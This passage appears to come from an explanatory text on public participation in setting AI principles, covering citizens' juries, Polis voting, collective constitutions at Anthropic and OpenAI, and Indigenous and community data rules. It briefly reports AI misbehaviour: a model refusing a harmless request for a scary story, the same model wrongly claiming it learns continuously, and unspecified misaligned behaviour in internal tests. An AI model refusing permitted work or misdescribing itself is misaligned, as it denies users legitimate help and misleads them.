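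Recommendations usually do not bind the body that commissioned them. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Citizens' jury* tells public bodies to follow the verdict or explain why they will not. Some critics think even this much influence undermines elected politicians, while participants may feel that an explanation is too little in return for five days' work. A duty to give reasons is a reasonable compromise for a public rule, because elected representatives remain responsible for the decision and voters can see which recommendations they rejected.

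Timing also affects how much influence a jury or assembly has. The English juries reported to a regulator that was already writing guidance and needed an answer. In Taiwan, a bill was already so far advanced that the assembly's influence is hard to detect. The best time is probably after an authority has decided to make a rule but before it has a draft to defend.

### Questions that suit a jury

A jury or assembly is a good way to specify a principle when values conflict, the rule will apply to many people, and more facts alone would not settle the question. For example, it could consider whether lenders should use a less accurate model if that lets them explain refusals, provided the regulator has evidence that lenders must trade accuracy for explainability. It could also consider whether approval rates should be equal across groups, or whether people who would repay should have the same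 chance of approval in every group.

A citizens' jury is a poor way to find out whether a bank's scoring model discriminates, which requires testing, or how many borrowers distrust it, which requires a survey. A jury is also too slow and expensive for the dozens of small decisions in a single product, such as the wording of a refusal letter. Workshops with borrowers can handle those decisions. A bank that has already signed the contract for its scoring system and will not reconsider should not ask a jury whether to use one.

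## Collecting principles from thousands of people online

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users affects more people and situations than a jury could hear about in a week. Some developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have therefore asked large numbers of people online how the models should behave. Participants can propose rules or judge a model's answers from home in one sitting, but they seldom hear evidence or argue with one another as jurors do.

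### How Polis works

Polis is open-source software that shows where a large group agrees and disagrees. Suppose the bank uses it to ask customers what fair lending requires.

1. The bank writes seed statements, such as "The bank should tell every rejected applicant the main reason". These show participants what kind of statement it is looking for.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass".
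3. Participants add statements of their own, and others vote on them.
4. Moderators remove statements that are abusive, irrelevant or repetitive.
5. The software sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they voted.
6. For each statement, it calculates how far all the groups agree.

Two standard statistical methods sort participants into groups. Principal components analysis condenses each person's votes into two coordinates, so that people who vote alike appear close together on a map. K-means clustering then picks a few central points on the map and assigns each person to the nearest one. The methods use only votes, so participants don't have to state their age, income or political party, and the members of a group may have nothing else in common.

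### Group-aware consensus

If organisers simply kept the statements with the most votes, a large opinion group could outvote a small one every time. Group-aware consensus is a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree. For a statement *s*, it multiplies together, for every group *g*, the estimated probability that a member of that group votes "agree":

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*)

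Suppose there are two groups, one twice the size of the other.

| Statement | Support in the larger group | Support in the smaller group | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |
| Y | 99% | 60% | 86% | 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.59 |

A simple vote would rank the two statements equally. With a cut-off of 0.723, as in the best-known use of the method in AI, only X qualifies. A statement can reach that cut-off with about 85% support in each group, or with 72.3% in one group if everyone in the other agrees.

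Only "agree" votes raise the score, so a "pass" from someone who finds a statement unclear lowers it as much as a "disagree". With more groups, the same level of support gives a lower score. A statement with 86% support in each of five groups would score only 0.47, so an organiser cannot reuse a cut-off from an exercise with two groups.

The formula gives each opinion group something close to a veto, since a statement that nobody in a group supports scores zero. An affected minority has this protection only if the software puts it in a group of its own. For example, 1,000 customers might take part, ten of them recent immigrants, and the software might find groups of 667 and 333. All ten immigrants oppose the statement "Applicants should have two years of credit history in this country", which would shut them out, but 87% of everyone else in each group supports it. The immigrants' opposition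 lowers the score from 0.76 to 0.75 if they all belong to the larger group, or to 0.73 if they all belong to the smaller one, so the statement passes either way.

Ten people are unlikely to form their own cluster unless they vote very differently from everyone else on many statements. An organiser who wants to protect a particular group therefore has to oversample it, ask participants whether they belong to it, and report the group's votes separately.

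### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write a constitution, or list of principles, for training a language model. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a grader model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle on the list. The developer then uses many such choices to train the final model. Anthropic's staff had written the constitution for its chatbot Claude, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the company wanted to see what the public would write instead.

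Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 US adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own, which reduced repetition and nonsense. Moderation left 275 statements. The organisers selected statements in order of group-aware consensus, highest first, until they had 95 distinct ideas, then wrote these up as 75 principles.

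About half of the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more weight on objectivity and balance, and more often described good behaviour than bad. It also included a principle that answers should be accessible to people with disabilities, a subject absent from both Anthropic's constitution and the seed statements. Participants raised it in three statements. This is the exercise's best evidence that an open invitation can bring up something the organisers had missed.

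Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and suggest that public participation in AI could "potentially transcend partisan divides". They measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed with a statement and the share who disagreed. The median statement scored 0.25, which is the score for a statement with 80% agreement and 5% disagreement.

But much of the agreement was on wording that hardly anyone could oppose. Under the final list, the model should choose the response that is "most acceptable", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one with "the most good qualities". Two seed statements took a clearer position, one putting the common good above individual preferences and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the opinion groups, so the organisers left both out, and the constitution has no guidance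 on a question that divided the participants. Any consensus score tends to favour vague statements, because a statement usually loses support as it becomes more specific.

### The choices organisers made

Anthropic's October 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* lists the judgment calls in unusual detail, and the organisers published the votes and their code. Outsiders can therefore test how other rules would change the result.

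| Decision | What the organisers did | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Balanced the sample by age, gender, income and region, and admitted only people who followed news about generative AI | Left out people whom AI affects but who pay it little attention |
| Seed statements | Wrote 21, basing seven on Anthropic's constitution | Suggested what a principle should look like and what it should be about |
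| Moderation | Removed about three-quarters of the statements | Excluded demands that training could not meet |
| Duplicates | Merged similar statements | Took extra weight away from ideas that many people had submitted |
| Cut-off | Kept 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution contained 95 | Tied the level of agreement required to the length of a company document |
| Wording | Turned "The AI should…" into "Choose the response that…" | Changed absolute rules into comparisons |
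| Conflicts | Gave no order of priority | Left the model to settle clashes between principles |

The screening test required participants to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read a news article about it in the past four months. The organisers added it because pilot participants without this background had submitted confused or off-topic statements. They assumed it would not bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, but many people who have heard of a product will not have both read and talked about it recently. A welfare claimant whose benefits depend on an algorithm could easily fail the test. A short explanation of the technology would have allowed more such people to take part, though the organisers say that other attempts to educate participants had not solved the problem.

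Judging by the published lists, at least nine of the 21 seed statements reappear in the final constitution, either almost word for word or merged with participants' statements. These include the seeds against torture and slavery, against threatening behaviour, and in favour of being as helpful as possible. Both accounts describe the seeds' influence as probably small, because there were so few among the 275 statements, but this overlap suggests it was larger. Participants did vote for these seeds, and might have proposed much the same without prompting. An organiser could test this by giving a random half of the participants a different set of seeds.

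The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria agreed in advance. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because a constitution alone cannot enable a model to do this. It also removed a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records. Training a model could not have put either demand into effect. But both were views about how AI should work, and a published list of rejected demands could have been sent to the company's managers or to lawmakers.

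Chance helped to decide which statements near the cut-off of 0.723 got into the constitution. If participants had spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each statement would have received about 139 votes, perhaps 93 from one opinion group and 46 from the other. A statement with 86% support in both groups would then score 0.74, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.10. An organiser could address this with a second round in which everybody votes on the borderline statements.

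Rewording also changed what some principles required. One seed statement was that the AI "should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity". In the constitution, this became an instruction to choose the response least likely to provide information without high confidence. If both candidate responses are guesses, the original rules out both, but the new version still requires choosing one.

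### What the constitution changed in the model

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own, keeping everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from people's comparisons (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
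| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The bias test consists of questions that cannot be answered from the information provided, and measures whether the model relies on stereotypes instead. The gap between the models was largest for disability and physical appearance, and Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small. On harmlessness, Huang and colleagues put the models 22 points apart, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. They call this only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference. They also label the scale "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, which makes it hard to tell which model did better.

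These results show that the organisers could replace a company's principles with the public's without making the model less capable, but not that participation reduced bias. An expert might have achieved the same result by writing a constitution with a principle on disability. With only one model trained on each constitution, it is also impossible to tell how much the scores would vary between training runs.

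The organisers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. They relied on examples, some of which show that an agreeable phrase can work badly in practice. One principle in the public constitution favours the response that is "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution refused, while the other model wrote one. Another principle favours responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered that it was designed to learn continuously, while the other model correctly replied that its knowledge was fixed by its training. Participants had voted on the principles without seeing such examples. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants some in future and giving them more room to deliberate.

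### Public input at Anthropic since then

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from the exercise to the constitution for its released Claude models, instructing Claude to be understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities. Most of the constitution's other principles had not changed since May 2023. The organisers of the exercise did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so readers cannot tell from the published results what disabled participants thought of the principle.

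In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. When it announced the change, Anthropic described feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but no public vote. Such a document would also be harder to write with Polis, because people can vote on separate sentences much more easily than on a long argument.

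Since the 2023 exercise, Anthropic has run two far larger studies of people's views on AI, but neither asked people to write or choose rules for the model. In December 2025, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. That study covered only people who already used the product. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who do not use AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts.

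A smaller project comes closer to doing that. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published in May 2026, describes dialogues with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes may inform Claude's constitution. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. This led to an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returns a reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly in several internal tests, though the company does not yet know whether the reminder or simply the pause was responsible. The discussion produced an idea that a vote on short statements would probably have missed, but specialists in a tradition are not a representative sample of the people who follow it.

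### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read or vote on the Model Spec. They had to be able to read English but could write their reasons in their own language.

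The company then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures participants' agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec, not public approval of the document itself. The Model Spec leaves much open to interpretation, and another model might have ranked the answers differently. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably influenced its reading. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the text. Several people who know the Model Spec well could check this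 by ranking a sample of the answers by hand.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a language model identified patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording, and kept the wording that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants' rankings. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed subtler points that the automated method missed, for example inferring from one conversation that participants wanted the model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent. The second method would be impractical with a million participants, because one researcher could not read all their reasons.

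OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It held back from allowing erotica for adults and political content tailored to its audience, although many participants were open to both. The company had some reason for caution, because participants had judged each answer in isolation. They did not have to consider what would happen if a campaign sent out millions of tailored messages, or how allowing erotica might affect children's safety. This was also a flaw in the exercise, because the organisers could have told participants about those risks and asked them to rank the answers again.

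Nobody asked the participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant. OpenAI lists this as a limitation, and it is a serious one because a ranking can have many explanations. A person who ranks a cautious medical answer last may want bolder advice, or may just think the answer is too long. Checking each proposal with some of the people whose rankings prompted it would take little work compared with the rest of the project.

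### Rating the reasons

The same participants had also recorded their reasons more directly, in data that OpenAI published in January 2026. They rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt, from −10 for something the answer should avoid to 10 for something it should do (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). They could also write their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

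A criterion tied to one prompt can be far more specific than a constitutional principle such as "Choose the response that is most acceptable." For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials and a discussion of whether people would work less.

The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues add up the criteria that it meets, weighting each one by

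average rating × (number of raters)^¼

and divide by the highest score an answer could reach. Participants never saw one another's additions, so each criterion that a participant wrote has just one rater. Suppose one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, while 16 people give another criterion an average of 5. Because the fourth root of 16 is 2, the two count equally. The rule lets a strong individual view register, but it also gives influence to someone who simply rates everything at 10.

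A core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt, after a language model and human reviewers merge duplicates and remove conflicts. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to avoid religious commentary, while others wanted it to include the Islamic context. The core version omits the Islamic context but keeps a request for simple analogies.

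Removing conflicts between criteria is also difficult. For a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, the core criteria require the model to avoid expressing personal opinions and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people agree with both criteria, but a model can't fully satisfy both if the parent disagrees with the second.

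In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores matched the group's average ranking more often, on about three-quarters of the pairs. They are therefore more useful for describing what a crowd wants than for predicting what any one person will prefer.

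### Asking again, in more countries

A single exercise cannot show whether views change as people gain experience of AI. The Collective Intelligence Project has since set up Global Dialogues, a recurring series in which people from many countries answer questions about AI, write responses in their own words and vote on each other's responses. If the questions and recruitment stay the same, researchers can use the repeated rounds to separate lasting concerns from reactions to recent news.

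Covering many countries leaves few participants in each. A sample of 1,000 people from 50 countries, for example, would average only 20 per country. Global Dialogues can help set an agenda, but an organiser who needs a rule for one country should recruit a separate sample there.

### Small groups that talk

Bergman, Marchal, Mellor and colleagues (2024) instead held deliberative discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States for *STELA*, a study of how language models should behave. They used examples of language model output to draw out the norms participants cared about. A group that might supply only a handful of votes in a national Polis exercise had its own discussion, where members could explain why an answer that looks harmless to others might offend or endanger them.

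Such discussions are slow and, like the hospital workshops in Geneva, cannot show how common a view is. Researchers also have to interpret what they hear, so their judgment affects the result, much as the moderators' did in the Polis exercise. But participants can correct a misunderstanding on the spot, which nobody did for the people behind OpenAI's proposals.

Developers usually choose which qualities to measure, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, before asking people to judge answers by them. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) instead asks a community which qualities matter for the way it would use a model. In a pilot with two communities, participants named priorities that standard tests leave out. Because the result is specific to a community and a use, a developer with many kinds of user would have to choose where to apply the method, ideally where a bad answer would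 do the most harm.

The bank could use both approaches. It could start with separate discussions among recent immigrants, rejected applicants and people with irregular incomes, and turn their concerns into seed statements in their own words. A large online vote would then show how widely other customers share those concerns. The bank should publish each group's support next to the overall score, and decide beforehand what happens if a group strongly opposes a popular statement. It could, for instance, send such a statement to a joint meeting of the group and other customers, where both sides would have to discuss actual loan applications.

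## Principles across cultures, and principles that communities write themselves

If people in fifty countries agree in an online vote that AI should be fair, the result doesn't show whether they mean the same thing by "fair". Global Dialogues has this problem too, because people in many countries answer the same questions but may understand the words differently. Organisers can find out what a shared principle means in each place, or leave communities to write their own principles.

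### Five values in ten countries

In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who knew both AI and a particular culture well. Three came from Bangladesh, two each from Nigeria and New Zealand, and one each from Ghana, Kenya, Zambia, Jamaica, Mexico, France and the United States. The researchers had identified 62 suitable people, and 17 agreed to take part. In video interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the researchers named five values common in AI ethics documents and asked participants to define each "based on your cultural context".

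| Value | Common reading in AI ethics documents | Reading that participants stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclosing how a system works | Being able to question and trace a decision, and so to judge whether to trust it |
| Fairness | Similar outcomes for different groups | Access to the system and a say in its design |
| Privacy | One person's control over personal data | Something that families and communities negotiate together |
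| Explainability | A technical account of an output | An account in local languages and familiar terms |
| Bias | Unrepresentative data | The dominance of some people's knowledge and norms over others' |

Accountability was not on the list, but participants raised it when they defined transparency. One described farmers who asked how an AI tool predicted rain and became uneasy about sharing their data when nobody could tell them. Participants also named values that standard lists tend to omit, including respect, community and collective well-being. As an example of missing respect, one cited systems that don't account for women who cover their faces for religious or cultural reasons.

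Oguine and colleagues use the term "translation gap" for the difference between a framework's intended meaning and the meaning people give it locally. Suppose the bank asks applicants for permission to read the payment records on their phones. An applicant agrees, so the bank has respected privacy by its own definition. But the records also show which relatives have borrowed money from the applicant, and the family believes the bank needed their permission too. Better wording on the consent form would not close this gap, because the bank and the family disagree about whose permission counts.

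The interviews are good evidence that informed people attach different meanings to the same word, but weak evidence that those meanings follow national cultures. With one to three people per country, the study cannot separate personal opinion from culture. Asking people to define a value from their cultural context also encourages them to look for differences. Many people in rich Western countries would say that fairness includes access, and the sample had only one person from France and one from the United States for comparison. The paper also attributes a remark about Māori families, who "talk about us, rather than I", to a participant listed under Bangladesh, so readers cannot safely match opinions to places. Oguine and colleagues do not claim that the interviewees represent their cultures, and they note that participants did not reject the five values.

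### Leaving AI until the third meeting

Experts who describe a culture still stand in for the other people who live in it. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) reports on a Dutch project that worked with patients directly. The 13 participants were women and non-binary people of colour who relied on the Dutch health system. Researchers recruited them through community centres and word of mouth, and divided them into groups of eight and five. Each group met in a neighbourhood community centre for four weekly sessions of three to four hours.

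1. Everyone answered one open question, about all the experiences with health care that had been important to them. The others could ask follow-up questions.
2. The group turned these stories into rules for health care.
3. Participants drew their experiences. They then discussed whether AI should play any part in responding to them and, if so, where and how. The researcher presented a real system under development, which estimates the risk of heart disease.
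4. Policy workers from the municipality joined the discussion, three in one group and two in the other.

This order changed what people asked. They had already talked about doctors who hurried them or prescribed painkillers instead of listening, so they asked whether AI would understand a patient any better. The developer of a heart-risk model might instead ask patients how to make it fairer or easier to understand. When participants discussed data, they kept returning to a recent breach of cervical cancer screening records, which was not part of the researcher's example. They wanted developers to investigate patients' experiences before designing anything, and to use those experiences again when judging the finished product.

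The researchers kept AI out of the early meetings to avoid steering participants, but some then found it hard to discuss a technology they knew little about. They spoke more easily after hearing about the heart-risk system and how developers build such tools, though still with less confidence than when they discussed health care. An organiser could still begin without AI, then explain it plainly before the third meeting.

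The fourth meeting was supposed to produce policy guidelines but produced none. Participants wanted to know why the health system was failing them, and some policy workers were frustrated that they knew so little about AI. The study calls this divergence "itself a methodological outcome", because it exposed the distance between the two sides. That is useful to know, but almost any meeting would count as a success by this standard. The policy workers could have drafted guidelines from the second meeting's rules and returned for corrections. The study also had no group that started with AI, so it can illustrate the effect of the order but not measure it.

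### The CARE principles

The Dutch participants wrote rules that nobody had to follow. Discussion groups such as those in *STELA* have the same weakness, since the developer still decides what to do with the answers. Some Indigenous peoples have more leverage because they claim authority over the data that developers need.

Participants at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted the CARE principles for Indigenous data in November 2018, according to ELOKA, an Arctic data service. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network with members from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the Nordic countries and elsewhere, published them in 2019. The principles complement an earlier set called FAIR, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share, but the Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* objects that emphasizing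 data sharing ignores history and differences in power, and creates a tension for peoples trying to gain more control over their data.

The definitions below follow LINCS's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, and the last column adds examples for a company that wants to build speech software.

| Principle | Meaning | Example of a question for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Data systems produce equitable outcomes for Indigenous peoples | Will speakers of the language get the software, and at what price? |
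| Authority to control | Others recognise Indigenous peoples' rights over their data and strengthen their authority over it | Who can refuse a new use of the recordings? |
| Responsibility | People who work with the data build respectful relationships and support self-determination | Will the company train local engineers? |
| Ethics | Indigenous peoples' rights and well-being are the main concern | Could the police use the software to identify speakers? |

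The CARE principles are as general as "fairness" and also need to be made specific. In *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), the Global Indigenous Data Alliance treats them as a minimum standard and gives priority to a community's own rules wherever they exist. Communities without such rules can use CARE as a starting point. The alliance wants the principles applied to data that outsiders have already collected as well as to new projects, which matters for AI because developers often train models on old archives.

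### Te Hiku Media's licence

The alliance's list of local resources includes a licence from Te Hiku Media, a charitable media organisation that belongs to five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand. In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, Kukutai (2024) explains that the government suppressed the Māori language for decades and that Te Hiku develops AI tools to help revive it. The language is legally a *taonga*, a treasure that belongs to the Māori people, and many Māori organisations regard data as a taonga too.

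Te Hiku began by recording elders, but needed many more voices to train its software, so it ran a public campaign. More than 2,500 people signed up within ten days to read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the resulting speech recognition system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English.

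Te Hiku collected the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and uses related licences for its software. One of these, the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, covers the interface through which other programs use its language tools. Te Hiku remains the guardian of the tools, and whoever submits data remains the guardian of that data. Guardians may let Te Hiku use their data to improve the service if the customs attached to the data allow it. Kukutai lists the prohibited uses: surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Anyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement to these terms.

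The licence comes close to turning the idea of guardianship into rules that someone can check. For example, an auditor could establish whether a customer had used the tools to track people. The final prohibition is much less definite, so Te Hiku has to interpret it when deciding whom to admit. This lets Te Hiku refuse uses that nobody foresaw, but applicants cannot always predict its decision.

The ban on building Māori collections also rules out some research that might help the language. Te Hiku defends the ban by arguing that opening tools and data to everyone would mainly help outsiders, because most Māori and other Indigenous people lack the resources to use them.

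Te Hiku also accepts restrictions on its own work. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, lists the conditions under which Te Hiku received previously broadcast recordings for its tools. They ruled out financial gain and any reuse beyond what the parties had agreed, and called for a review of how well the tools handled dialects and names no longer in use.

A contract binds only those who sign it, so it does not bind a company that copies Māori speech from the open web. New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act includes no collective right. Kukutai concludes that Māori communities may be the best defence against misuse. Communities can use technical controls on access to enforce their terms. For example, the Māori company Āhau lets families store encrypted genealogical records on their own devices or on a computer their kin group controls, and keeps no copy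 on company servers. Such controls cannot retrieve recordings that are already in someone else's training data.

Māori also disagree about the terms. Taiuru, who writes on Māori data, has proposed five alternatives to Te Hiku's licence and complains that the debate has neglected traditional Māori models of ownership in favour of European ones. The technologist Amber Craig rejects the language of ownership and describes data as a living treasure for people to look after (Hill, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, 2026). Te Taka Keegan, the developer of a new Māori voice model at the University of Waikato, wants three iwi to be its guardians instead of the university. Keegan also favours separate tools for different dialects, because a standard form of Māori loses some of the language's richness (interview in Te Ao Māori News, *University of Waikato AI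 voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI*, 2026).

### Queer in AI and its limits

A community can also form around a shared identity, with members across the world. Queer in AI, a volunteer network of researchers, grew out of an informal meeting at an AI conference in 2017. By early 2023 it had about 870 members in more than 47 countries. In *Queer In AI*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), who helped to organise the network, describe its work and are frank about where it falls short.

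Three principles guide the network: decentralised organising, community leadership and intersectionality, which is attention to how forms of disadvantage such as racism and sexism combine. Members have turned their experiences into specific demands. During the pandemic, online conferences required attendees to register under their legal names, so transgender participants could be addressed by names they no longer used, and some chat software blocked the word "lesbian". Members wrote a guide advising organisers to collect legal names only when absolutely necessary and to explain how they will use data on gender. They also built a tool that checks whether a paper cites authors by outdated names, and a major computational linguistics association made it part of its publishing system. Few conferences have adopted the guide, which each was free to ignore. The tool needed only the association's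 agreement to reach every paper the association published.

Ovalle and colleagues group the network's problems under three headings.

Queer in AI had a president and officers for its first two years. It dropped them because no small group could represent such a diverse community, and moved nearly all its planning into open chat channels. But experienced organisers still have more influence than new members, who may not know how an informal network makes decisions. Discussions involving personal information have to stay private, which concentrates power further.

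Members need good English, an internet connection and enough income to work unpaid. Meetings tend to suit European and American time zones, and the network has few contacts in much of the Global South. Organisers report exhaustion and anxiety, which fall more heavily on disabled and neurodivergent members.

Queer in AI, a network, had an income of about $97,000 in 2022, of which $78,000 came from companies. Some of these sponsors were technology companies that members accuse of serious harm. The network has turned down several sponsors, and it lost $20,000 a year by dropping Google in 2021.

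In 2022 Queer in AI declined a request from a large conference on language technology in Abu Dhabi to approve safety measures, partly because approval would have meant speaking for all queer people. The network also considered the attempt to involve it predatory. Organisers who want a community's endorsement should expect this kind of refusal, and they should not describe the group's involvement in a way that implies consent.

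### Do principles need a local author?

Supporters of local principles sometimes argue that a principle has no real content until the people who live with it have decided what it means. "AI should respect privacy" rules out almost nothing, while Te Hiku's terms specify what a developer should not build. They add that universal frameworks also come from particular places, usually rich countries. One participant told Oguine and colleagues that people who apply their own ethics to a culture they know nothing about are practising a form of colonialism.

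A principle can be definite without input from the people it affects. A regulator can make "fairness" definite by setting a limit of five percentage points, without consulting anybody, and some universal norms, such as the ban on torture, are already fairly definite. Involving a community is still worthwhile because its members know about harms that outsiders miss and may have a better right to decide.

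Opponents worry first about fragmentation. A developer with users in a hundred countries cannot negotiate with every tribe, town and network, and it may leave small languages out. Oakland, California, wrote its own privacy principles, and other cities could write incompatible ones. Supporters can answer that communities can share a format and still set their own terms. Kukutai describes ten digital labels that communities attach to biological and environmental data. The categories, such as whether a community is open to commercial use, are the same everywhere, but each community supplies its own conditions. One label covers data in which several communities have rights. Labelling makes the conditions easier to find, but it cannot settle a conflict between communities that give opposite instructions.

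A second worry is that a community's dominant members will write the rules and present them as everyone's. Queer in AI's account of its own hierarchy supports this, even though the network works hard at sharing power, and other communities may not want to share it. Supporters reply that governments and large companies dominate international frameworks at least as much, and that members can reach their own community's leaders more easily. The 13 Dutch patients show that people in a rich Western country may also find its national standards as foreign as people abroad do. Both sides therefore need a way to find out who took part and who objected, and the risk of domination justifies examining a local process closely but not automatically replacing it with a global one.

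### When a local meaning conflicts with a human right

Principles that conflict with human rights are harder to manage. Collective well-being was one of the values that Oguine's participants found missing from standard lists. In a country that criminalises same-sex relationships, officials could invoke it to justify AI that identifies gay people from their activity on dating apps. Ovalle and colleagues report that surveillance of such apps has already outed queer people. In 1994, the UN Human Rights Committee found that Tasmania's ban on sex between men violated the right to privacy, even though the state's elected parliament had kept the law. By the same reasoning, a popular vote would not make the dating-app system acceptable.

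Supporters of local principles can fairly answer that gay residents are local too, and that a definition officials reached without them is not the community's. But this answer holds only if every member has equal standing, whether or not the community's leaders agree, so anyone who relies on it has accepted at least one principle that does not depend on local consent. The interviewees who condemned the poor pay and conditions of workers who label data for AI also accepted such a principle, since they did not mean that this treatment was wrong only by the customs of their own country.

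Human rights can be collective as well as individual. The UN's Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples affirms collective rights, and requires Indigenous institutions and customs to accord with international human rights standards. The Māori advocate Dayle Takitimu asks for human rights, the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi and Māori interests in data to shape AI together (Tukaki, 2026, *Māori Rights Must Shape AI Future, Says Dayle Takitimu*). New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner has also said that protecting privacy must include recognising Māori perspectives on data (Tukaki, 2026, *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data*).

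Sometimes an individual and their group both have a serious claim to control the same data. Many Māori consider genealogical data, including DNA, sacred. Suppose a Māori woman with a hereditary illness wants to give a DNA sample to researchers who are training a diagnostic model, and her tribe objects because the sample also reveals information about her relatives. She alone decides if privacy belongs to individuals, but if privacy is collective, the tribe has a say, and its refusal restricts what she can do with information about her own body.

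Requiring both the patient and the tribe to agree would protect each from disclosure by the other, but it would also let the tribe veto her decision. That veto is easier to defend for a research database, which thousands of strangers may use for decades, than for a test her doctor needs to treat her. A hospital could let her decide alone about her own treatment, but require the tribe's agreement before anyone uses her sample to train a model. She still could not donate if the tribe refused, so she should be able to appeal to people outside its leadership.

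## What organisations do with the input

Te Hiku Media can withhold its recordings from a developer that won't accept its terms. Few participants control anything the organiser needs, so the organiser usually decides what to do with their contributions once a workshop or vote is over.

A shift worker might say at the bank's workshop, "My income changes every month. No computer should judge me on it." The remark could be dropped at any of four stages before it affects how the bank lends.

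| Stage | What the bank does | How the remark can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Sets the question for the workshop | The question is how the model should treat income, so the facilitator puts the remark aside as off-topic |
| Summarising | Turns the discussion into a report | The report lists "concerns about income data" |
| Feasibility review | Has engineers, lawyers and product managers assess each proposal | They suggest using average yearly income and mark the concern as resolved |
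| Final sign-off | Has executives approve the product | They postpone the change because it would delay the launch |

By the end, nobody at the bank has told the shift worker "no", and the bank can truthfully report that it consulted people with irregular incomes.

### What surveys of practice have found

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* draws on a review of 80 papers describing AI systems designed with participants, and on interviews with 12 of the papers' authors. Participants had far more say over what users see than over what the system is for.

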